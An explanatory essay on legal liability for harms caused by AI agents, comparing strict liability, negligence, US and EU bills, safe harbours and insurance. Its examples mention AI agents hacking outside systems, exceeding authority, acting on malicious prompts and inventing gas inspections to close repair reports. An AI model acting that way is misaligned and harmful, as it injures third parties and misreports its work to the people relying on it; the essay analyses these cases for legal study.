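Strict liability alone cannot deter a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. A developer would go bankrupt long before a claim reached $10 trillion, so the rest of the claim gives it no further reason to be careful. Weil proposes adding punitive damages for the larger risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose a model has a flaw that, if the model is released, creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a one-in-five chance of a $100 million accident.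 If the developer expects a court to add $5 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, its expected punitive damages when deciding whether to release the model are also $1 billion.

Weil acknowledges that companies might respond by preventing the embarrassing small accidents and leaving the larger danger in place. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the catastrophic risk, and the size of the award would depend heavily on how strongly the two risks are correlated. If a cheap filter halved the chance of the $100 million accident but barely changed the chance of the catastrophe, failing to install it would justify only a small award. Weil also concedes that liability is unlikely to deter a catastrophe that isn't preceded by smaller, more likely incidents.

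The idea faces serious legal obstacles. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless defendants, whereas Weil wants to use them to put a price on risk. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution, and the award in the example is 50 times the compensation. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) is more favorable to the idea, because the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly in view of the harm the defendant's scheme could have caused. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuring people who are not in the case, and that would exclude nearly all the victims of an imagined catastrophe.

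Another difficulty is that a jury has no record of past catastrophes to help it choose between experts' estimates of the risk. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the award is $5 billion under the first estimate and $500 million under the second.

### The CLAIM Act

US Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents harm them. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Under the bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, by contrast, a developer is liable only if it fails to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills.

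The tenant and the outside company both look like third parties, since neither chose or used the AI agent. A landlord suing over its own losses would find it harder to claim that status. It also matters whose agent it is. The landlord's agent runs on the developer's model, but the integrator built it, so the developer would have good reason to argue that it was the integrator's agent.

According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a discussion draft, which invites comment and has no legal force. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that they are planning many AI bills, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) lists company liability among the subjects. Bills that the current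 Congress does not pass lapse in January, so Trahan will probably have to introduce hers in the new Congress.

She would then need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. His administration supports liability in principle. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, want to rely on existing law instead of new rules (Eastland, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). Existing law mostly requires fault or a defect, so it doesn't impose the liability Bessent's words suggest. Even Hawley's approach puts him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

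### A model bill for catastrophes

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for state legislatures. The bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models to be an abnormally dangerous activity, so courts would not have to weigh the Restatement's factors. It has no effect until a state adopts it.

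The ARCH Act covers only catastrophic harm, which means at least one of the following:

- 100 or more deaths
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of something similarly important to the state
- more than $1 billion in property damage

Deaths and injuries count toward the Act's threshold whether they come from one event or add up over 12 months across all of one developer's models. Oddly, if a model's mistakes with gas reports killed 99 tenants in a year, their families would have to rely on ordinary law, but one more death would apparently let all the families use the Act.

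Liability falls on frontier developers, meaning those that have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations (a number each state could change) and control a model able to cause such harm. If one frontier developer builds on another's model, both can be jointly and severally liable, and each can claim contribution from the other based on their shares in causing the harm. A developer may not argue that its model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. It can still argue that the model did not cause the harm, that its own part was too remote, or that the harm was below the threshold.

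The Act exempts integrators, deployers, users, cloud companies and universities, but they remain liable under other laws. Any contract that makes one of them reimburse a frontier developer for liability under the Act is void. Victims can sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury, even if the developer's terms of service require arbitration. A state's attorney general can also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap for attacks on critical infrastructure.

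*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) argues that victims cannot prove what was careless about design and testing decisions made inside a few laboratories, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses. Both arguments apply equally well to small accidents. A single poisoned tenant has less money for experts than a thousand victims in a class action, so the difficulty of proof is a better reason for Trahan's approach than for a bill limited to catastrophes.

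### Would strict liability make developers more careful?

Axios describes liability as a direct financial incentive to find and fix risks before release. Whether the incentive is strong enough depends on how often victims win and how much the developer has to lose.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $50 million harm, and a $300,000 precaution would cut the chance to 0.2%. The precaution would reduce the expected harm from $500,000 to $100,000. It is worthwhile for society as a whole because it prevents $400,000 of expected harm at a cost of $300,000.

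A developer that cares only about its own costs would choose as follows:

| Rule | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if victims can always prove fault | $500,000 | $300,000 | Takes the precaution |
| Negligence, if victims can prove fault in one case in four | $125,000 | $300,000 | Skips it |
| Strict liability | $500,000 | $400,000 | Takes the precaution |
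| Strict liability, if the developer has only $10 million to lose | $100,000 | $320,000 | Skips it |

Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing for any remaining accidents, so its only cost is the $300,000. Under strict liability it also pays for those accidents, which adds $100,000.

The result depends heavily on the assumed figure of one case in four. With these numbers, negligence gives the developer a financial reason to take the precaution if victims can prove their case more than 60% of the time. Strict liability relieves victims of proving fault, but they must still prove that the AI system caused the harm. If they could do that in only half of cases, the developer would expect to pay $250,000 without the precaution and $350,000 with it, and would skip it. The developer would have a financial reason to take the precaution under strict liability only if victims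 could prove causation more than 75% of the time. NTIA, a US government agency, warned in *Liability Rules and Standards* that such proof can be hard to obtain. Strict liability therefore also depends on good logs.

The last row of the table shows what happens when a developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes. A developer with $10 million goes bankrupt whether it causes $10 million of harm or $50 million, so it ignores any loss above $10 million. With these figures, the precaution is worth buying only if the developer has at least $37.5 million to lose. The largest developers have that much, but they can also cause far larger harms. The ARCH Act's findings describe catastrophes that no victim or deployer could absorb or insure against, and some of these would also bankrupt the developer. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) proposes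 compulsory liability insurance as part of the solution.

### Useful models that developers might withhold

Ramakrishnan is the main academic critic of strict liability for frontier AI. He prefers negligence, partly because it takes more account of benefits that a developer creates for others but cannot charge for.

The same example illustrates his concern. Suppose the developer would earn $350,000 from releasing the model, before paying for the precaution or any accidents. Under a negligence rule that worked perfectly, the developer would buy the precaution and make $50,000. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $50,000, so it would not release the model. If the public would have gained nothing beyond what it paid for, this is the right result, because the model would do more harm than good. But if the public would have received another $1 million in free benefits, such as medical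 discoveries, society would lose a net $950,000.

Supporters of strict liability can answer that a company blasting a tunnel for a hospital still has to pay for its neighbours' broken windows. If a product does more good than its maker can charge for, a government can subsidise it instead of leaving victims to bear their own losses. This is fair to the victims, but neither draft comes with such a subsidy.

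Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would make negligence easier to prove. He would let the plaintiff reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model behaves much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or is clearly less safe than people are entitled to expect. In the calculation, this would raise the share of cases that victims win from 25% to perhaps near the 60% that negligence needs. The developer could still persuade the jury that it had been careful, so the tenant might well lose in the no-fault variant.

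Strict liability should discourage testing and disclosure somewhat less than negligence does, because the developer has to pay compensation regardless of what it knew. But Ramakrishnan thinks no change in the liability rules can solve that problem, and concludes that regulators or independent experts need to check models before release.

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas, objects that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers, and that norms for AI are too new for courts to apply existing tort law. Weil (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Liability* that blocking state rules would leave "a regulatory vacuum". The point about new norms is an objection to negligence, since a court applying strict liability does not have to decide what reasonable care is. The ARCH Act's computing threshold would exempt small developers.

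### Deployers' choices and open-weight models

The landlord, not the developer, decides whether to let an AI agent close gas reports unchecked. If the developer always pays, the landlord may take less care. On the other hand, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay sceptical of AI liability, questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risks. In *Liability for AI Harms*, a Cognitive Revolution interview, Weil discusses how to share responsibility among model makers, application developers and users.

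One compromise is to let victims recover all their damages from the developer and let the developer claim contribution from a careless deployer. The ARCH Act, however, provides for contribution only among frontier developers and cancels indemnities from everyone else. A developer that paid for a disaster caused mainly by a reckless deployer would have to rely on the state's general law on contribution, which might not cover its claim. Developers could charge more for risky uses, but an express right of contribution from deployers would do more to keep deployers careful.

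Open-weight models are a harder case for strict liability because anyone can download and change them. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), it cannot withdraw them, fix a flaw or stop someone from removing the safeguards. Under the ARCH Act, a frontier developer that publishes weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model and its derivatives for five years after release.

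Critics can object that this makes a developer pay for strangers' choices, and that few companies would publish a powerful model on those terms. Supporters can reply that publication is the developer's last chance to control the risk, so the law should make it think hard at that point. Both arguments are right, and their relative weight depends on how dangerous the model is. The Act's drafting is more clearly at fault, because it also makes developers liable for "all catastrophic harm" from a frontier model without mentioning foreseeability or a time limit. A plaintiff injured in the sixth year would surely rely on that clause.

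### Strangers and people in someone's care

Under a nondelegable duty, what matters is usually the relationship between the victim and the deployer. Strict liability for developers requires no earlier relationship with anyone. The difference is clearest when nobody was careless:

| Victim | Nondelegable duty on the deployer | Abnormally dangerous activity rule | CLAIM Act draft | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
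| Poisoned tenant | Recovers if the court judges the AI agent's conduct by an objective standard | Doubtful, because misfiling reports is not the typical danger | Probably recovers | Does not recover, because the harm is too small |
| Outside company with damaged computers | Probably does not recover | Might recover if the court accepts the analogy with blasting | Probably recovers | Does not recover unless the attack also causes a catastrophe |
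| Families of 150 people killed when an AI agent shuts down a power grid | Few recover, because most have no tie to the deployer | Might recover | Probably recover | Recover if a frontier developer's model caused the deaths |

Trahan's draft is the most promising option for the outside company. Under it, the victims of the July attack would receive compensation whether or not OpenAI's tests were careless. Nondelegable duty is better for the tenant today, because courts already recognise the landlord's duty, so the tenant does not have to wait for Congress. A tenant with both claims could pursue whichever defendant was solvent.

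Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply. A judge only has to find that the developer's model caused the harm, whereas holding the landlord liable in the no-fault variant requires deciding what a careful person would have done in the AI agent's place. But while a tenant knows who the landlord is, a company whose computers fail overnight may not know that an AI agent was responsible, let alone whose model it ran on.

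## Statutory duties of care, safe harbours and insurance

The CLAIM Act would hold developers liable even if they had been careful. The other main American proposals either make liability depend on carelessness, recklessness or a defect, or leave the grounds of liability unchanged and are meant to ensure that someone can pay.

| Proposal | Who would owe what, and to whom | Gap it would narrow |
|---|---|---|
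| Negligence with a malfunction rule | Developers owe reasonable care to anyone their models might injure | Proof gap |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers owe injured people compensation for carelessness or a defect, and a deployer pays if the developer cannot | No-fault gap if the product was defective; part of the payment gap |
| Model bill on product liability | Every company that helped to cause the harm owes the victim compensation for a defective model | Proof gap and payment gap |
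| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers owe hacking victims reasonable safeguards, and operators must not deploy AI agents recklessly | Intent gap |
| Safe harbour | Developers owe auditors and the public information, and victims lose some claims | Proof gap, if victims can use the audits |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers owe money to people with valid claims against the companies they cover | Payment gap |

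### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it is general. The same model may write a letter, diagnose a patient or run a company's computers, and a rule designed for one of these activities may fit the others badly. Product liability, for example, usually requires a product that somebody has sold or distributed. OpenAI had not sold the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because it was still testing them. A developer whose poor security lets thieves copy a model's weights has not sold them the model either. Negligence law can deal with both situations, because liability depends on whether the company behaved reasonably.

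He still wants courts to change negligence law, starting with the kinds of loss it covers. Courts now restrict claims for lost income alone or for emotional harm. Under his proposal, outsiders could bring these claims against a developer if its model behaved much like a person committing a serious wrong. Suppose an AI agent deliberately floods a company's booking system with requests for a week to keep other customers out. A person who did that might be committing a crime, so the company could sue for its lost income. It could not sue if the agent had sent a few messages to the wrong address and an employee had spent an afternoon dealing with them.

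Courts limit claims for financial loss because one accident can cost thousands of businesses money. Ramakrishnan's proposal keeps this limit for ordinary mistakes. It would not prevent a very large number of claims if an AI agent attacked a payment network, but those are also the losses that it is hardest to justify making victims bear.

His malfunction rule addresses the proof gap. Inventing an inspection is close to fraud, so the poisoned tenant could reach a jury without the developer's test records, and the developer would have a strong reason to produce them. Jurors may find it hard to excuse a company whose software did something that would be a crime for a person, so the rule could come close to strict liability for the worst behaviour. A careful developer could still explain what it did and try to show that the integrator's settings were the real cause.

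### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, which would include both the model company and the integrator in the landlord example. The landlord is a deployer because it uses the system.

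An injured person could win against a developer by proving that it caused the harm in any of these ways:

- It was careless in designing the system.
- It carelessly failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.
- It made an express promise about the system that turned out to be false.
- It supplied the system in an unreasonably dangerous, defective condition, even if it had taken all possible care.

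In the no-fault variant, the tenant would rely on the claim about a "defective condition". The bill does not define that phrase, which comes from the second Restatement of Torts. Courts have often read it by asking what an ordinary consumer would expect, and an ordinary consumer would not expect a repairs system to invent gas inspections. But the bill's most useful aid to proof, which lets a court infer a defect from the accident itself, expressly applies only to claims of careless design.

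The bill covers financial and reputational injury as well as physical harm, so it goes much further than ordinary product liability. The bill is less clear about who can sue. It defines a claimant as any "person", including a company, but the section that creates the right to sue mentions only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The outside company with the damaged computers might therefore have no claim, even though the bill's headings refer to "harm to business or consumer".

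A deployer is liable in the same way as a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. If the landlord had switched off a confirmation step using a setting the integrator provided, that would probably have been neither, because a modification is substantial only if the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate it.

A deployer that has done neither can ask to be dismissed from the suit. The court must agree if the developer is a party, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay any likely judgment. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. The deployer can then claim the money back from the developer, although that right is worth little if the developer is bankrupt.

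This arrangement protects the tenant from a developer's insolvency and gives landlords a reason to buy from companies that can pay. But it assumes there is only one developer. If the integrator is insolvent and the model company is not, the bill does not specify whether the landlord can leave or must take the integrator's place. The bill also makes a developer and a deployer that are both at fault "jointly and severally liable", but only for the portion of harm that each caused. These terms conflict, so a court would have to decide which to apply.

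Dismissing the landlord from the suit would not end the tenant's claims under state law. The dismissal rule covers only suits under the bill. The bill overrides state law only where the two conflict, and it allows states to give stronger protection. The tenant could still argue that the landlord breached a nondelegable duty.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that this bill and another of Hawley's would set back American AI and the economy. The requirement of reasonable care is a weak basis for that objection, since negligence law already imposes it. The bill's treatment of past events is easier to criticise. The bill, Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm came earlier, and a developer cannot go back to take precautions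 or add the cost to prices it has already charged.

### Keeping the whole supply chain in the case

*Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, Tsalidis's model state bill from the Future of Life Institute, treats deployers differently. It makes a frontier model a product and its developer the manufacturer. If the model is defective, every developer, distributor and deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm is jointly and severally liable. The bill defines "deployer" to include companies that integrate a model, so the term covers both the integrator and the landlord.

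If the integrator were insolvent, the tenant could collect the $2 million from the landlord or the developer, as long as that company's conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. The company that paid could then claim contribution from the others. A court would divide the loss according to how much each company contributed to the harm and the defect, what that company could find out about the model, and how close its actions were to the accident.

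The bill would make contracts matter much less. It voids any promise to reimburse a frontier developer for liability under the bill, and any contract term that limits claims under the bill. If those claims include contribution claims, the landlord whose contract capped the integrator's liability at $12,000 could seek the full $600,000 share from a solvent integrator.

The tenant would still have to prove a defect, but the bill directs courts to consider whether a person could realistically have understood and stopped what the model was doing, whether the companies had reasonable safety procedures, and whether the developer had tested the model properly before release. Neither an approval button that nobody has time to use nor proof that the developer followed the best current practice would be a complete defence.

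Frontier developers would also have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years. If a developer could not produce the relevant records, the court could assume that those records would have counted against the developer. This would help with the proof gap, but the duty would not apply to the integrator or the landlord. In the example with three companies' AI agents, the missing message might be in a log that only one of the smaller companies could have kept.

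The bill would rule out the autonomy defence, as AB 316 does in California. In the no-fault variant, however, a developer with good tests, good records and workable controls would have a strong argument that its model was not defective.

### The proof rules that Europe dropped

The European Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have left each country's rules on fault and compensation mostly in place, but would have helped claimants in two ways.

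A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, as defined in the EU's AI Act. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty of care, but the company could have tried to prove otherwise.

The directive would also have let a court presume that a company's carelessness caused an AI system's output, if that link was reasonably likely. This would have helped a victim who could prove that the company was careless and that the output caused the harm, but not that the carelessness caused the output. For example, the tenant might prove that the integrator skipped a required test, but not that the test would have stopped the AI agent from closing the gas report. For systems outside the high-risk category, the court would first have had to find that proving the link was excessively difficult.

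These rules would not have helped the tenant in the no-fault variant, because the tenant still had to establish fault. The landlord's repairs agent also might not have counted as high-risk, and then the disclosure rule would not have applied.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Industry groups and some governments had argued that it was unnecessary alongside the new Product Liability Directive and the AI Act. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, opposed the decision.

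The Product Liability Directive keeps similar aids to proof, but only for claims by individuals against manufacturers and certain other suppliers for certain kinds of harm. Someone who sues a deployer for negligence, or a company that sues over lost money, has to rely on national rules of evidence, which differ widely. The withdrawn directive would have covered both kinds of claim.

### Two Senate bills on AI agents

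Hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, suggests that Congress may need to change the law. On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to do so, the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

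葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, describes a US senator's bill that would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to provide reasonable safeguards against it. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. The bill would allow both state attorneys general and the federal government to bring cases.

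Hawley has described the standard more narrowly, announcing plans to hold companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call. A reckless company knows about a serious risk and ignores it, whereas one that "should have known" may only have been careless. The difference matters because Murphy has said that executives could face prison, and it is much less common to imprison people for carelessness than to make companies pay compensation for it.

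The requirement that a developer should have known about its agent's hacking ability may also rule out few claims. After the incidents of 2026, any developer of a frontier model would struggle to say that it did not know. Most cases would depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable, which is a familiar question in negligence law.

The main effect for victims would be that they no longer had to find a human who meant to enter their computers. California's allegations about OpenAI's test environment would fit the developer's standard fairly well. In the outside-company variant, the company could sue the developer under the hacking statute if the safeguards were poor. A claim against the landlord would probably fail, because the landlord had no idea that its repairs agent might attack anyone. If everyone had taken reasonable care, the company would recover nothing.

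Bailey, the former Justice Department official, told Johnson that amending the hacking law might not help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. A rule that applied only to AI agents would treat them differently from other programs that spread out of control. Hawley and Murphy could answer that an AI agent may choose a target nobody gave it, which ordinary programs seldom do. Paul Ohm, who testified at Hawley's hearing, urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for developers.

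Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act deals instead with the relationship between an AI agent and its user. According to a summary by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), it would require AI agents to protect their users' data and act transparently in the user's best interest, and would create a federal registry of trusted AI agents. These duties could help the man whose AI agent agreed to an expensive sponsorship in Davos. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives a similar example, in which a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The law firm expects disputes over liability when an AI agent misreads an instruction, exceeds its authority or acts on a malicious prompt.

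A duty to the user does little to protect third parties. The landlord's AI agent works for the landlord, not the tenant, so closing repair reports quickly might even look like good service. An agent that removed a stranger from a fitness class would also have served its user's interests.

### Immunity in exchange for audits

A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it submits to audits, publishes information or follows an approved standard. Liability gives developers a reason to avoid testing and disclosure, which the safe harbour is meant to remove.

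In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House, proposed that governments license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. The tenant could probably still sue, since the building manager did not misuse the model. The protection would matter more if a criminal had told the AI agent to attack the outside company.

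The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give an AI developer immunity when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, made an error while using its AI to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish technical information about the model and its instructions, and keep that information up to date. It would lose the immunity if it had been reckless. When the developer was immune, a patient would have to recover damages from the doctor, who would know more about the model but might still be unable to test it.

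The main objection to safe harbours is that they give a company little reason to do more than the standard requires. Suppose a certified developer still expects to cause $100,000 of harm, and spending another $40,000 on testing would prevent $50,000 of it. The testing is worth doing, and a developer that has to pay for the harm would do it, but one with full immunity has no financial reason to because it wouldn't pay for the harm anyway.

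Courts have long resisted letting an industry set its own standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The AI LEAD Act and the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill follow this tradition by providing that compliance with a safety regulation does not by itself defeat a claim.

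This problem is greater for AI agents than for tugs because good practice changes quickly. A standard that seemed strict in January 2026 might not have covered what the Hugging Face attack revealed in July. Private auditors may also compete for clients by being lenient, since developers pay them and can choose another.

Certification could avoid some of these difficulties by creating a presumption that the developer was careful, instead of granting immunity. A victim could rebut the presumption with evidence that the developer had ignored an obvious danger. Legislators could also combine protection with a compensation fund. Since the 1980s, American vaccine makers have been largely protected from lawsuits, and a tax on vaccines has funded payments to people who suffer certain injuries, without proof of fault. It would be harder to decide which injuries qualified for a similar AI fund, because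 AI agents can cause almost any kind of loss.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) calls for more research on combining liability approaches for AI agents. One sensible combination would be to protect developers from punitive damages if they tested thoroughly and disclosed the results, while still letting victims claim compensation. This would give developers less reason to avoid tests without leaving victims to bear their own losses.

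### Federal drafts that would override state law

Nearly all the claims the tenant could bring today depend on state law, so Congress could help developers simply by overriding it. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override burdensome state laws and stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models.

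The draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* proposes a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state rules. Its opening principles endorse liability for "reasonably avoidable and preventable harm" and tort law's tradition of reasonable care. A statute like this could suspend AI-specific regulations without affecting negligence claims.

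The effect of a federal AI law on tort claims would depend largely on its wording. Federal law prevents states from imposing different safety "requirements" on medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that this barred negligence and strict liability claims over an approved device, because a tort judgment is also a kind of requirement. A law that overrode state "requirements" for AI could therefore end the tenant's claim against the developer without mentioning lawsuits. It could also override AB 316 and restore developers' autonomy defence. To prevent this, Congress would need to state clearly that it was preserving ordinary tort claims. The AI LEAD Act similarly sets a national minimum that states can exceed.

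The administration has also sought voluntary commitments. Roll Call reports that in September 2026 AI executives signed a White House document on safety values, which Trump called "morally binding". An injured person could not sue merely because a company broke such a commitment, but the commitment might be useful evidence of what the company considered reasonable.

### Compulsory insurance

A winning claim is worth little if the defendant has no money. States require most drivers to carry liability insurance for this reason, and legislators could require the same of companies that build or deploy AI agents. If the insolvent integrator in the landlord example had $1 million of cover, its insurer would pay the $600,000 share that the tenant might otherwise lose. That cover would be far too small if the integrator's product poisoned ten tenants.

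Compulsory insurance can also make companies more careful. The developer in the earlier example would skip a $300,000 precaution against a $50 million harm because it had only $10 million to lose. If the law required $50 million of cover, a premium that exactly matched the risk would be $500,000 without the precaution and $100,000 with it, so the developer would save $400,000 in premiums by spending $300,000 on the precaution.

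This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer took the precaution. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, the precaution again saves the developer nothing. Insurers therefore need test results and incident reports, and they have a better reason than most auditors to read them carefully, because they pay the claims if they miss a risk.

Liability insurance usually pays only when the insured party is liable. In the no-fault variant, an insurer would therefore refuse to pay the tenant, because the companies it covered owed nothing. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 avoids that result for self-driving cars. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Under a similar rule for AI agents, the tenant would not have to work out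 which company was at fault. The rule would be harder to apply to AI agents, because an agent has no number plate to identify it and may cause harm that nobody notices for months.

Insurers have been moving to exclude this risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time.

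An insurance exclusion for generative AI could leave a small landlord with a $2 million bill. If an AI agent ignored a gas report and a tenant suffered carbon monoxide poisoning, the insurer could argue that the injury arose from generative AI and refuse to pay. The landlord may not expect this, since its ordinary policy would cover the poisoning if a caretaker had ignored the report. A landlord that owes a nondelegable duty therefore needs to check its policy before it lets an AI agent handle gas reports.

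The exclusions are understandable because one flaw in a widely used model could produce many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 landlords, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $2 million claim in a given year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about one claim a year. If all the landlords use the same model, there might instead be a 1-in-10,000 chance that one flaw produces 10,000 claims, which would cost $20 billion. The average annual loss is $2 million in both cases, but few insurers could survive a $20 billion loss. Specialist insurers such as Armilla and AIUC now sell policies for AI failures, though these policies have limits, and AIUC audits AI agents against its own standard.

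For even larger losses, legislators could follow the American system for nuclear accidents. Each operator must buy a large amount of private insurance, and after a serious accident all operators contribute to a shared pool. Together these layers provide about $16 billion. The system also caps the industry's liability, so victims of a larger disaster would depend on Congress for the rest. Legislators would also have to decide who must join an AI pool, which would be difficult because integrators and deployers greatly outnumber nuclear operators.

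Insurance is also poorly suited to liability for intentional wrongs. California does not allow insurers to cover losses that the insured caused wilfully, or to pay punitive damages. A company that committed a crime under the Hawley–Murphy bill would generally have to pay its own fines.

### Making the AI agent itself liable

Another way to assign responsibility would be to let people sue the AI agent itself. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots that would make them responsible for damage they caused. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission did not adopt it. Utah and Idaho have since barred legal personhood for AI, and the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would do the same.

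Holding an AI agent itself liable would not ensure that victims are paid, because a judgment against the agent is worthless unless it has assets or insurance. Someone else, most likely the company that deployed the agent, would have to provide them. A careless company could then give the agent $10,000, let it handle dangerous work and tell a victim to collect from the agent. Companies already try to limit their losses this way through subsidiaries with little money. Requiring the agent to carry insurance would protect victims better, but it would be simpler to require the company to buy the insurance and keep the company liable too.

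The idea is more useful if an AI agent has no identifiable owner. Someone might release an agent that runs on an open-weight model, earns cryptocurrency and rents its own servers. If that agent damaged the outside company's computers, the company might have no deployer to sue. If a court could treat the cryptocurrency as the agent's own property, the company could collect damages from it, provided someone could find and seize it.
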